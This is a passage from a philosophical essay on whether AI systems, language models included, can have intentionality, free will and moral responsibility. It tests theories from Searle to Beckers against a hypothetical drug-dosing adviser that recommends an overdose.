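The best-known argument that computers lack intentionality is Searle's (1980) thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can follow the rules to identify symbols by their shape and hand back other symbols in response. With good enough rules, people outside would take his answers for those of a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands none of the Chinese.

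Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality. He left open whether something other than a brain could have it. He took it to be an empirical fact that certain brain processes produce intentionality, and inferred that any other mechanism that produced it would need causal powers equal to the brain's. The symbols in the Chinese room have only derived intentionality, meaning they are about things only because people interpret them that way.

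According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument is directed against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. A functionalist can agree that the man in the room understands nothing, because he is only one part of the system, and ask whether the man, the rules and the symbols together have states with the causes and effects that define understanding. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Functionalists doubt that his sense of not understanding would reveal everything going on in such a system. The thought experiment is therefore most persuasive to people who already trust that sense to show whether understanding is present.

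### Friedman and Kahn's drug machine

Friedman and Kahn applied Searle's argument to responsibility in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), which Weckert (2007) reprinted in *Computer Ethics*. Their example is an intensive-care system that monitors patients and adjusts their drugs itself, like the dosing adviser but without the nurse. They asked whether it could be even partly responsible for giving the wrong drug.

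They began with two deaths. In both, a boulder falls on a hiker. In the first case the ground under the boulder has shifted. In the second someone has pushed it, wanting to kill the hiker and knowing that it would. Only the second case involves anyone to blame, and Friedman and Kahn put this down to intentionality. They defended three propositions:

1. Moral agency requires intentionality.
2. Human intentionality really does cause human actions.
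3. A computer, as people could conceive of one in 1992, cannot have intentionality.

Friedman and Kahn included the second proposition because someone could also equate people with computers by claiming that people's beliefs and desires have no effect on what they do. They admitted that nobody can conclusively refute this claim, just as nobody can prove that they are not a brain in a vat. But they saw no evidence for it, and accepting it would mean giving up the distinction between accidental and intended harm. They relied on the Chinese room argument for the third proposition.

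The boulder cases are not enough to establish the first proposition. The person who pushes the boulder wants a death, understands what boulders do and chooses freely. The ground does none of these things, so the comparison cannot show which of them responsibility depends on. The comparison also involves a deliberate killing, whereas the adviser's overdose looks more like negligence. Dennett quotes a definition of a guilty mind from a dictionary of philosophy that lists negligence beside purpose and belief, and classes negligence as "nonmental". A doctor who carelessly overlooks a blood test is to blame even if she intends no harm, because she was able to notice the test. A lack of intentions would therefore not exempt the adviser unless it also explained why the adviser was unable to notice such a test.

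Friedman and Kahn allowed that some other material or structure might one day have a mind. Language models are not clearly an example. They contain learned numbers instead of a rule book, but they still run as programs on digital computers. A person in a room with enough time could do the multiplications by hand, so Searle's argument, if it works at all, applies to language models too.

### Johnson's five conditions

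Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, separated intending from aboutness more carefully. She listed five conditions that behaviour typically has to meet before philosophers count it as action and judge it morally:

1. The agent has internal mental states such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward event and rationally direct it at something in the world.
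4. The outward behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on a being that it can harm or help.

She granted that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. The adviser's internal states make a figure appear on a screen, and the figure leads to an injury. In her view, computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states, and even if people stretched the word "mental" to cover computers' internal states, none of those states would count as intending to act.

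Johnson used an example to illustrate what she thought an intending adds to beliefs and desires. John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun. John shoots and Jack does not, because only John forms an intending to act. Johnson traced this difference to freedom, which she admitted is somewhat mysterious. Some computers are also unpredictable, but she held that we have no way of knowing whether they are unpredictable in the way that matters morally. That would justify suspending judgment, but she drew the much stronger conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents.

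Someone who does not share her view of freedom can understand intention differently. The philosopher Michael Bratman connected it with planning. In his account, a person who intends to travel on Friday has settled on going and arranges other plans around the trip. A computer could have a state that plays this role, though whether the state must also arise from freedom is a separate question.

Johnson's account of machine intentionality does not depend on mental states. Designers make an artifact so that it is "poised to behave" in certain ways, and it stays that way after they have gone. A landmine may kill a child years after a war, although neither its designer nor the soldier who laid it intended to kill that child. Johnson thought the explosion should not be treated as a natural event, because the intentions of both people explain why the mine was there and why it went off. She applied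 the same reasoning to a program that breaks into computers and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does, but they are taking a risk. In her view, the designer, the user and the program act together.

This explains well why the designer remains responsible, but it is less convincing as a reason to exclude the program. Johnson argued that the program learns only as people programmed it to learn, but this overlooks Turing's distinction between fixed learning rules and the rules a machine learns. Her account treats the difference between a learning program and a landmine, which never acquires a new response, as only one of complexity.

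### The intentional stance

There are three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An engineer could work it out from the voltages in the chips, and a programmer from what each part of the program is for. An opponent would do better to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make a sensible move. Dennett calls the last approach the intentional stance. In his terms, an intentional system is anything whose behaviour this stance predicts and explains. When Kasparov was attacking Deep Blue's king, the computer spent a move capturing a stray pawn. Dennett explains the move by saying that Deep Blue had figured out that it had enough time and security to make it.

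An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it attributes beliefs too freely. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. If something that simple can have beliefs, then having them is little evidence of responsibility. Critics also object that treating something as if it had beliefs doesn't give it any. Dennett rejects this contrast between real and as-if beliefs, since he thinks that human beliefs, too, are whatever the intentional stance successfully picks out.

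According to Coleman's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel used a modified version of this idea in 1985 to argue that a computer could have intentionality and could therefore be responsible for its decisions. In *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks*, Bechtel (1996) later explained where he thought Searle had gone wrong. People who think about rain can also say to themselves "I am thinking about rain". They have one system that represents the rain and another, language, that describes what the first is representing. Because the description comes so easily, the meaning of the thought seems directly present to them in a way it could never be to a machine. Bechtel thought this was an illusion produced by using one set of representations to specify the content of another.

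If he is right, people's confidence in their own meaning is no evidence that they have a special kind of meaning. That does not show that computers have meaning too, and Bechtel did not think every program could have it. He argued for putting neural networks into robots, where the networks' states would be connected to things the robots sense and act on. By that standard, it is doubtful that a system that handles only text and records can mean anything.

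Bechtel also disagreed with the idea that designers are simply reckless if their machines are unpredictable. The philosopher Larry May had suggested to him that such designers resemble people who get drunk and are then to blame for whatever they do. Bechtel pointed out that people don't get drunk to solve problems better, whereas designers build these systems because they expect good results. He preferred to compare designers to parents, provided that they had taken proper care, as good parents do.

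### Why Dennett requires beliefs about beliefs

Dennett does not think that every intentional system can be responsible. The chess computer Deep Blue could hardly do anything wrong, because cheating was not among its options. A human grandmaster might throw a game to save a life or keep a promise, and people could blame a grandmaster who didn't. To face such a choice, Deep Blue would need to perceive much more of the world than a chessboard and manage many projects at once. It would then have to watch for its own bad habits, oversights and dead ends. Dennett concludes that it would need higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires.

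Dennett calls this a necessary condition for moral responsibility, partly because a system without it cannot examine and correct the policies it acts on. Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, but its designers had built this in, and it could not discuss or criticise how it evaluated positions. HAL notices when it meets something new and complains of a suspicion it cannot get rid of. Shortly before the astronaut disconnects it, HAL declares its enthusiasm for the mission. Dennett asks whether HAL means this, and observes that a being able to mean it must also be able not to mean it. Sincerity and deceit both require a grasp of one's own state of mind.

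Wilson, discussing an earlier essay of Dennett's, explains that reciprocity requires beliefs about beliefs, and that communication requires a third level, because a speaker intends the listener to recognise what the speaker intends. Wilson also points out that Dennett, to be consistent, has to attribute these higher levels on the same pragmatic grounds as the first. The old worry about the stance therefore applies to the higher levels too. If a machine counts as doubting its own belief whenever that description is useful, critics will say that this doubt is no more real than the thermostat's belief.

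The requirement is still reasonable. Dogs have beliefs and desires, but people don't hold them morally responsible. A doctor who realises that her opinion rests on two unusual cases can discount it, and this kind of control makes it fair to criticise her for being overconfident.

HAL would also need to know enough about human life to understand what its actions do to people, though Dennett requires only a little of this knowledge, since obtuse people are responsible too. He thought the only practical way to build such a machine was to let it learn through a body, and he bet on Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at MIT was building. Language models have since learned to converse fluently and acquired a great deal of knowledge about people, mainly from text. Dennett's forecast did poorly, but his theory doesn't depend on it, because he had said that the body was only a practical requirement.

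### Powers on acting from one's own reasons

Thomas Powers had worked with Johnson on the intentionality of artifacts, but he came to the opposite conclusion about computers. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), he argued that future computers could be moral agents in a fully traditional sense. He did not want to rely on the intentional stance, because he thought a computer's reasons had to actually cause what it did. He defined a moral agent as anything that acts from its own reasons and thereby harms or benefits a moral patient.

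Powers imagined a computer that kills a man named Jones. The computer has a state that represents where Jones is, another that represents that Jones is to be killed, and a command to use lethal force. Powers thought that people would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states produced the killing in the program's normal operation, but not if an electrical surge flipped some switches and the machine killed Jones as a result. This matches the difference between an inferential mistake and a malfunction.

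Even in people, a desire can cause behaviour without being the reason for it. Suppose a nurse wants to poison a patient, and the thought upsets her so much that her hand shakes and she draws up too much of the drug. Her desire caused the overdose, but she did not give the overdose for that reason. A computer's states would likewise have to produce its behaviour through what they represent, and finding a state that represents something among the causes does not establish this.

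Powers answered Searle by distinguishing external intentional states, such as sentences on a screen, from internal ones. The Chinese room is about the outputs, whereas responsibility depends on the internal states that cause them. Someone might search the circuits for these states and not find them, but Powers replied that a brain scan would not show a person's reasons either. Reasons belong to a different level of explanation, although they depend on the physical one. He also said he could think of no possible evidence that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it.

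That reply shifts the burden of proof too easily, because nobody can prove that a thermostat's states mean nothing to it either. His comparison with children is more helpful. A child gets its genes and most of its early instruction from other people, yet comes to have reasons of its own. So an outside origin cannot be what makes a computer's states merely derived.

### Keshet's argument about language models

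The case against machine intentionality now has a version aimed at language models. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are meaningful to the agent itself, and the ability to regard actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
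4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

To explain intrinsic intentionality, Keshet compares a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. The adviser's inferential mistake does not fit either description neatly. The adviser's hardware and program worked as they should, and it still produced a false conclusion about this patient. Keshet could answer that the conclusion, like the reading, is false only by human standards. But the adviser still did not malfunction, and the thermometer comparison does not cover errors that occur when everything works.

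The title refers to how language models produce text. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the system selects one. Suppose "30" has a probability of 0.7, "6" has 0.2, and all other tokens together have 0.1. If the system samples at random from these probabilities, it will write "30" about 70% of the time and "6" about 20% of the time. Keshet is right that this variation is no evidence of choice, because a random draw does not make anyone the author of the result.

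But a system can also take the most probable token every time. It would then write "30" on every run, and the interesting question would be how "30" came to have a probability of 0.7. If the adviser weighed anything, it did so while calculating the probabilities, before the draw. Keshet's argument about sampling therefore refutes the suggestion that randomness gives a model free will, but leaves open whether that calculation was a way of responding to reasons.

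Keshet bases this claim on training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in human text and its success is measured against statistical patterns in language rather than truth. This leaves out the later training on feedback, in which the model generates whole answers and is rewarded for the better ones. For a math problem or a piece of code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. More importantly, what a process rewards does not determine what it produces, since natural selection rewarded reproduction and produced people who mean things by their words.

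Keshet considers four objections. Against Dennett, Keshet argues that the intentional stance is a way to predict a system, not an account of what it is. Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Compatibilists say that responding to reasons is enough for freedom, and Keshet replies that models don't recognise reasons as reasons. The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that the same model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding.

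The reply to functionalism fails because functionalists care about how a system's internal states interact, and two systems could give the same outputs while differing completely inside. The point about promises is better, since a person who contradicts herself can be called on to give up one of the claims. A model can also withdraw a claim when someone shows it the contradiction, but it may defend the claim again in the next conversation, which is a good reason to doubt that it had committed itself.

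### Does the adviser's sentence mean anything?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only because the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. For example, "That five-year-old is quite tall" is true of a boy of 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. They think that without a speaker who intends one comparison, nothing settles what the sentence means.

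The adviser told the nurse that similar patients had needed 30 mg. "Similar" works like "tall", because it depends on which features count. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, nothing settles which patients the adviser was referring to, so strictly it told the nurse nothing, although the nurse may have taken it to mean something definite. One could reply that the adviser used particular features in its calculation, and that these could fix the comparison. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask why making that calculation counts as intending to refer to the patients it picks out.

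The words could also have meaning without any such intention, according to a proposal by the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. The proposal is based on Ruth Millikan's theory of language, in which a linguistic form has a function and is about something when it performs that function through a mapping onto the world. Grindrod holds that language models use such a mapping when they produce words. The paper objects that even if the theory is correct, it cannot justify attributing mental states to the models. The adviser's sentence could then be about patients without the adviser believing or intending anything.

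### Evidence from inside language models

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal features that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used for particular tasks, then altered some of them to check that they had the effects the tracing suggested. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features associated with Texas became active, although the prompt did not mention Texas, and the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

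This counts against any version of Keshet's fourth premise that assumes models contain only associations between words. An intermediate state stood for Texas and helped to cause the answer, roughly as Powers's account requires. But this finding does not show that the state was about Texas for the model. Searle could say that the state was a useful label in the rule book, and that a system can follow the rules without understanding what the label means.

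The same team studied how the model wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began a second line that ended in "rabbit", features for that word were already active. When the team suppressed them, the model ended the line in "habit" instead. The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and written the line to reach it. This bears on Johnson's first condition if intending is a kind of planning. If intending must arise from freedom, as she believed, the experiment cannot settle whether the model intends anything. The method is also limited, since the team found its tracings satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

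Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, tested self-monitoring in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was working and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the most effective setting. In another test, he put an out-of-place word into the model's own answer and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually answered no, but it tended to answer yes if he had also inserted the pattern for that word into its earlier processing.

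These results are relevant to Dennett's requirement and to Keshet's claim that models cannot regard outputs as their own. In the second test, the model seems to have used a record of its earlier state to decide whether an output was intended, which is at least a functional version of owning an action. But with a success rate of 20 percent, it missed most of the insertions, and the experiment does not show that a model stands by what it accepts. Whether any experience lies behind such reports is a further question.

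*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes the middle position that the models have rich internal representations but lack unified beliefs or intentions. It recommends using words such as "belief" only for carefully specified functional roles. A model can represent Texas in one answer without having the stable, connected set of beliefs that a person has. This lack of unity may be a bigger obstacle to responsibility than a lack of meaning, and experiments can measure it, whereas they cannot measure intrinsic intentionality.

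### What each side would conclude about the overdose

For Searle, Friedman and Kahn, and Keshet, the figure of 30 mg was about the patient only because the staff read it that way. On their view, the adviser did not misjudge anyone, any more than a thermometer misjudges a room, and only the people who built it and relied on it could be to blame. They would hold this view even if we found a state inside the adviser that stood for the patient's blood test.

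Johnson would call the adviser part of the action but not an agent. Its developers prepared it to recommend doses and the hospital put it on the ward, and both took a risk by using a system whose conclusions they could not foresee. She would examine the adviser's design as closely as anyone's conduct, because how people built it matters morally.

Powers would ask why the adviser recommended 30 mg. If it represented the patient as needing a higher dose, and made the recommendation because of the content of that representation, the harm came from its own reasons. By his definition, it would then be a moral agent, even if it did not understand that it could be wrong. Bechtel would probably first ask how the adviser's internal states were connected to actual patients, beyond the records it had read.

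Dennett's view makes it important how the computer responded when the nurse asked about the dose. An adviser with beliefs about its own beliefs could have noticed that the figure rested on a doubtful grouping of patients and gone back to the blood test. The computer in the example repeated its conclusion. It may have been unable to question its own judgment, in which case Dennett would exempt it from blame, or it may have been able to but did not do so, in which case it might still be to blame. The hospital could investigate by giving it other doubtful cases, challenging its answers, and seeing whether it goes back to the evidence.

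## Whether a programmed system can be free enough to be blamed

Many people would exempt every computer from blame, even one that can question its own judgment, because they think a computer can never do anything except what it does. Applied to the dosing adviser, their argument runs as follows:

1. The recommendation of 30 mg followed from the adviser's design, the data its developers trained it on, and the patient's record.
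2. Given all of these, the adviser could not have recommended anything else.
3. Nobody is responsible for an act unless they could have done otherwise.
4. The adviser is therefore not responsible for the recommendation.

### The same argument applied to people

The nurse's decision to give the drug also had causes. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. If it is true, the nurse's genes, training and tiredness fixed the decision. In that case, the argument that a computer can't be blamed because its design, data and input fixed its output also applies to the nurse.

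It makes no difference that people consist of living cells. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's description of the human body as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each "a mindless mechanism". Some philosophers conclude from this that nobody is ever free. That conclusion does not support the standard view, which holds people responsible but not computers. Defending that view requires an argument that applies only to computers.

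Libertarians about free will (unrelated to the political movement) think that free choices are not determined, so they could say that people make undetermined choices and computers don't. But it is easy to build a computer whose output is undetermined. An engineer could connect the adviser to a device that detects radioactive decay and use each decay to select 6 mg or 30 mg. This would give the adviser less control over its recommendations, for the same reason that Keshet gave when she denied that random sampling is choice. Chance in the brain has the same drawback. If a random event in a neuron settled whether the nurse questioned the dose, the outcome was a matter of luck.

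The libertarian Robert Kane replies that chance matters only when someone is already torn between two sets of reasons and would stand behind either decision. This better explains how an undetermined choice could belong to a person, but the explanation relies mostly on the person's reasons. To exclude computers from moral responsibility, Kane's followers would have to show that computers cannot have competing reasons, and showing that computers are deterministic would not establish this.

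List cites a recent survey in which almost 60 percent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, who think that freedom is possible even if determinism is true. Compatibilists have to reject one of the argument's premises. Some deny that determinism removes alternatives, and others deny that responsibility requires alternatives.

### Could the adviser have done otherwise?

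Compatibilists who keep the requirement of alternatives often read "could have done otherwise" conditionally, as Coleman may have done. On this reading, an agent could have done otherwise if different reasons would have led it to act differently. The second premise is then false, because the adviser would have recommended 6 mg if the earlier cases had pointed to the ordinary dose.

The conditional reading is too weak to establish responsibility, because even a thermostat satisfies it. The thermostat would have left the heating off if the room had been warmer. Now suppose a nurse is so terrified of a consultant that she cannot bring herself to object to a dose. She also satisfies the reading, because she would have objected if she had decided to, but her terror prevented her from deciding to. If Coleman did rely on this reading, she needed a further condition to exclude both cases.

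In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the requirement that people must have been able to act otherwise to be morally responsible. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses an example of the kind Frankfurt introduced. Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Jones does not know that a man called Black was watching. If Jones had not used the poison, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. Jones could not have prevented Smith's death, yet he seems fully responsible for it because Black never intervened.

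One can build a similar case for the adviser. Suppose the hospital had installed a faulty back-up rule that would have changed any lower figure to 30 mg. On the day of the overdose, the adviser reached 30 mg by itself, so the rule changed nothing. The screen could not have shown a lower figure, but a rule that was never triggered is no reason to excuse the adviser. If the adviser is exempt from blame, it must be because of the process that actually produced the figure.

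Defenders of the requirement, including Kane and David Widerker, ask how Black could know in advance what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. If Jones were a computer, Black could predict the decision by running an exact copy first. So the example should persuade us that an agent can be responsible for an outcome it could not have avoided, unless we are sure that determinism exempts everyone from responsibility.

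### List and Martela on free will in AI

List keeps the requirement that a free agent could have acted otherwise, and argues that AI systems can meet it. He discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly told the Church, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett took this as a free act by someone who could not have acted otherwise. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

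In List's account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Having alternatives is the hardest condition for a deterministic machine to meet, and List's solution depends on levels of description. An engineer could describe the adviser just before its answer by listing every number in its memory, and this description allows only one result. A doctor might describe it as having read the record and weighing 6 mg against 30 mg. Many different lists of numbers fit the doctor's description, and some lead to 6 mg and others to 30 mg, so both answers are possible under that description. List argues that this is the relevant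 kind of possibility, because we explain what agents do by saying which options they had, how they evaluated them, and why they picked one.

A critic will answer that the numbers in memory were already fixed, and that 6 mg was an option only because the doctor's description left those numbers out. Likewise, players could draw any card from a shuffled pack as far as they know, although the order is already fixed. List can reply that the pack is not an agent and that nobody explains the order of its cards by its goals. This reply is fair, but it means that alternatives add little to his account once a system counts as an agent with goals. He nearly says so himself, since he holds that anyone who explains a system's behaviour by its goals must assume it has alternatives.

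Causal control is easier to test. According to List, a state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. Suppose the adviser represented the patient as belonging to the higher-dose group. Researchers could check whether its dose figure fell when they removed that representation, and rose when they inserted it for similar patients. The experiment that replaced Texas with California inside a language model was an intervention of this kind.

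In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List defends human freedom on similar grounds, as a higher-level phenomenon that we need to explain what people do. His position is consistent, because he asks no more of computers than of people. But his conditions are easy to meet. Deep Blue had a goal, legal moves to choose from, and internal evaluations that made the difference to which move it played. If Deep Blue had free will in List's sense, then blame requires much more than that kind of free will.

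The Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela applied Dennett's and List's conditions for free will to two AI agents that run on language models: Voyager, which explores the video game *Minecraft*, and Spitenik, an imaginary military drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he found that generative AI has goal-directed agency, makes genuine choices and controls its actions. He claimed only "functional" free will, which does not require consciousness or an exception to the laws of physics. Neuroscience News says one implication of the study is that moral accountability may shift from developers to AI agents. That does not follow from free will in List's sense alone, because Voyager can choose between mining and building without understanding that anyone could be wronged.

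*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List for treating functional autonomy as free will, and warns that this could help developers evade responsibility. It cites experiments in which people ascribed free will to humanoid robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. These experiments are evidence of what people ordinarily mean by "free will", so they count against List if he is describing the ordinary concept. They matter less if he is right that courts use his narrower concept when they ask whether a defendant was sleepwalking or acting under a compulsion.

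### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza accept Frankfurt's lesson and look at what actually produced an act. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they propose that people are responsible for an act if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. They call this process the "mechanism", even in people. Jones's mechanism is his ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, one keeps the deliberation the same, leaves Black out, and asks what Jones would have done if, say, he had learned that a child might drink the poison.

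The same procedure works for the adviser. One leaves its learned rules alone and changes the case.

| Change to the case | Response that would follow the reasons |
|---|---|
| A new blood test clearly rules out the higher dose. | The figure drops to 6 mg. |
| The same blood test appears at the end of the record instead of the beginning. | The figure does not change. |
| The patient understands the risks of the higher dose and refuses it. | The adviser stops recommending it, even if it disagrees with the patient. |
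| The nurse mentions that the hospital earns more from the higher dose. | The figure does not change. |
| The nurse asks "Should I hold back the 30 mg?" instead of "Should I give the 30 mg?" | The adviser switches between yes and no, but its advice stays the same. |

An adviser could respond to medical reasons, such as blood test results, but miss a moral one, such as a patient's refusal. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise at least some moral reasons. That ability would be the main difference between the adviser and a very good thermostat, which responds only to temperature. A responsible agent has to recognise that a patient's refusal counts even when it makes the treatment worse.

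Fischer and Ravizza also separate recognising a reason from reacting to it. The adviser might write that the blood test rules out the higher dose and then recommend 30 mg anyway, just as a smoker can agree that she ought to stop and then light another cigarette. They require a regular, intelligible pattern of recognising reasons, but the mechanism need only act on a sufficient reason in some possible situation, because they think that someone who can react to one reason can react to others. This is plausible for the smoker, who would put out the cigarette if there were a gas leak, but less plausible for language models, whose abilities are uneven. A model can handle a hard case and fail on an easier one that differs only in its wording, so success in one case is weak evidence that it can succeed in others.

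In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current language models are already weakly reasons-responsive, meaning that in at least some alternative situation they would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Her evidence is that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. For example, someone commenting on a friend's mediocre novel cannot be both completely frank and as encouraging as the friend would like. No exact rule settles such cases, so a model has to work out what the aims require in each one. Sekatskaya also asks why a system that can respond to a user's reasons could not respond to reasons of its own.

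Her conclusion about weak responsiveness is reasonable, but Fischer and Ravizza thought weak responsiveness was not enough for responsibility. An adviser that ignored blood tests, allergies and refusals, but lowered the dose whenever a patient was over ninety, would be weakly responsive. We would not trust it, and we would doubt that it understood why age matters.

Coleman's claim that autonomy is competence, not choice, makes most sense as a claim about this kind of responsiveness. An agent is competent in this sense if it reliably notices the reasons for and against an act and does what they support on balance. Such competence is compatible with determinism, just as a calculator can be deterministic and good at arithmetic. But engineers use "autonomy" in a much weaker sense, calling a vehicle autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, learn, and act without an operator. *Anthropomorphism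 in the age of Large Language Models* suggests the name "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives. A guided missile is autonomous in this weaker sense even though it cannot recognise a reason to turn back.

### Do language models follow moral reasons or wording?

Psychologists have run tests much like the one in the last row of the table. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to several language models and compared their answers with those of people in the United States. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the experimenters phrased the question. A model with this tendency tells a nurse not to give the drug if she asks whether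 to give it, and not to withhold it if she asks whether to withhold it. The researchers found the same biases with everyday dilemmas from the website Reddit. They also compared versions of a model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

The word "withhold" in a question is not a reason for or against giving a drug, so these results are evidence against the models regularly recognising moral reasons. But the models also changed their answers when the dilemmas changed, so they may have recognised some. People are also inconsistent, and we don't exempt them from responsibility because of it. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the tests need repeating on the models that hospitals would use today.

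Good answers would not settle the matter either, as Julia Haas and colleagues explain in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model trained on millions of human discussions of right and wrong may reproduce a good answer without following the reasons for it. They call this the facsimile problem and recommend tests that try to distinguish the two. In the dosing case, a tester could invent a refusal unlikely to appear in any textbook, such as a patient who accepts the drug only on days when her sister can visit. An adviser that respects this condition, and stops applying it when the patient withdraws it, is doing more than matching a familiar example.

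### Beckers's definition, worked through

Beckers proposed a formal definition of responsibility for AI systems that does not require them to understand reasons at all. It requires only that an agent caused an outcome and believed that it had a better option. More exactly, an agent that performs action *A* is responsible for outcome *O* if:

1. *A* caused *O*.
2. The agent believed that some alternative would have made *O* less likely, or would have left *O* equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

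For causation, Beckers adapts an idea from the legal scholar Richard Wright, who treats a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. If two assassins shoot a man through the heart at the same moment, he would have died even if one of them had held fire. But each shot was sufficient on its own to kill him, so each assassin caused his death. Beckers extends this to chains of causes and adds that the agent must have had an alternative that would not have led to the outcome along the same chain or part of it. In the dosing case, the adviser's recommendation and the nurse's trust in it were together sufficient for the injection, and the injection was sufficient for the harm. A recommendation of 6 mg would not have led to the harm along this chain, so the adviser caused the harm.

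To apply the second part, suppose the adviser believed that recommending 30 mg carried a 2 percent chance of serious harm, and that asking a pharmacist first would have cut that chance to 0.1 percent. The adviser then believed it had a safer option, so it is responsible for the harm under Beckers's definition.

The clause about equally likely outcomes covers agents who think their choice makes no difference. Each member of a firing squad may be certain that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots. Shooting still makes him more likely to be a cause of the death, and Beckers thinks it would be unacceptable if nobody were responsible. The adviser would be in the same position if it believed a doctor would order 30 mg regardless of its advice.

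Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. One finds the alternative that makes the outcome least likely (call it *B*) and, if several are tied, takes the one least likely to cause it. Then:

*d* = [Pr(*O* if *A*) − Pr(*O* if *B*)] + α × [Pr(*A* causes *O*) − Pr(*B* causes *O*)]

The second bracket counts as zero if it is negative, and α sets its weight. In the example, the first bracket is 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019. If the adviser believed that it would be a cause of any harm that followed, the second bracket is also 0.019. With α at 0.5, the degree is 0.019 + 0.0095 = 0.0285. If the adviser had believed that 30 mg was 90 percent likely to cause harm, the degree would have been about 1.35, so the definition treats recklessness as far worse than taking a small risk.

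But under this definition, overconfident agents escape responsibility too easily. Suppose the adviser had estimated the risk of harm from 30 mg at 0.1 percent, the same as if it asked a pharmacist first. If it saw no better option, it would not be responsible, even though the only change is that it is more confident in its mistake. The adviser in the original case, which inferred that this patient needed 30 mg, was probably closer to this version. A doctor who had overlooked a blood test could not excuse herself by saying that she felt sure of the dose.

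Beckers describes the requirement as being able to foresee the outcome, but the formal definition uses what the agent actually believed. Using the probabilities that the adviser should have reached from the record could fix this mismatch. Someone would then have to decide what the adviser was capable of noticing, which brings back the question of competence.

The definition also leaves out how burdensome the alternatives would be. An adviser that could have reduced the risk slightly by waking six specialists in the night would be responsible for not doing so. Beckers accepts this because responsibility in this sense comes before blame, and leaves burdens and moral seriousness to a later theory of blame. On freedom, Beckers assumes that a system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. This rules out malfunctions, but it takes for granted the control that defenders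 of the argument from programming deny. We can use the definition to work out which outcomes an AI system would be responsible for, provided that it can be responsible at all.

### Whether installed values can be the agent's own

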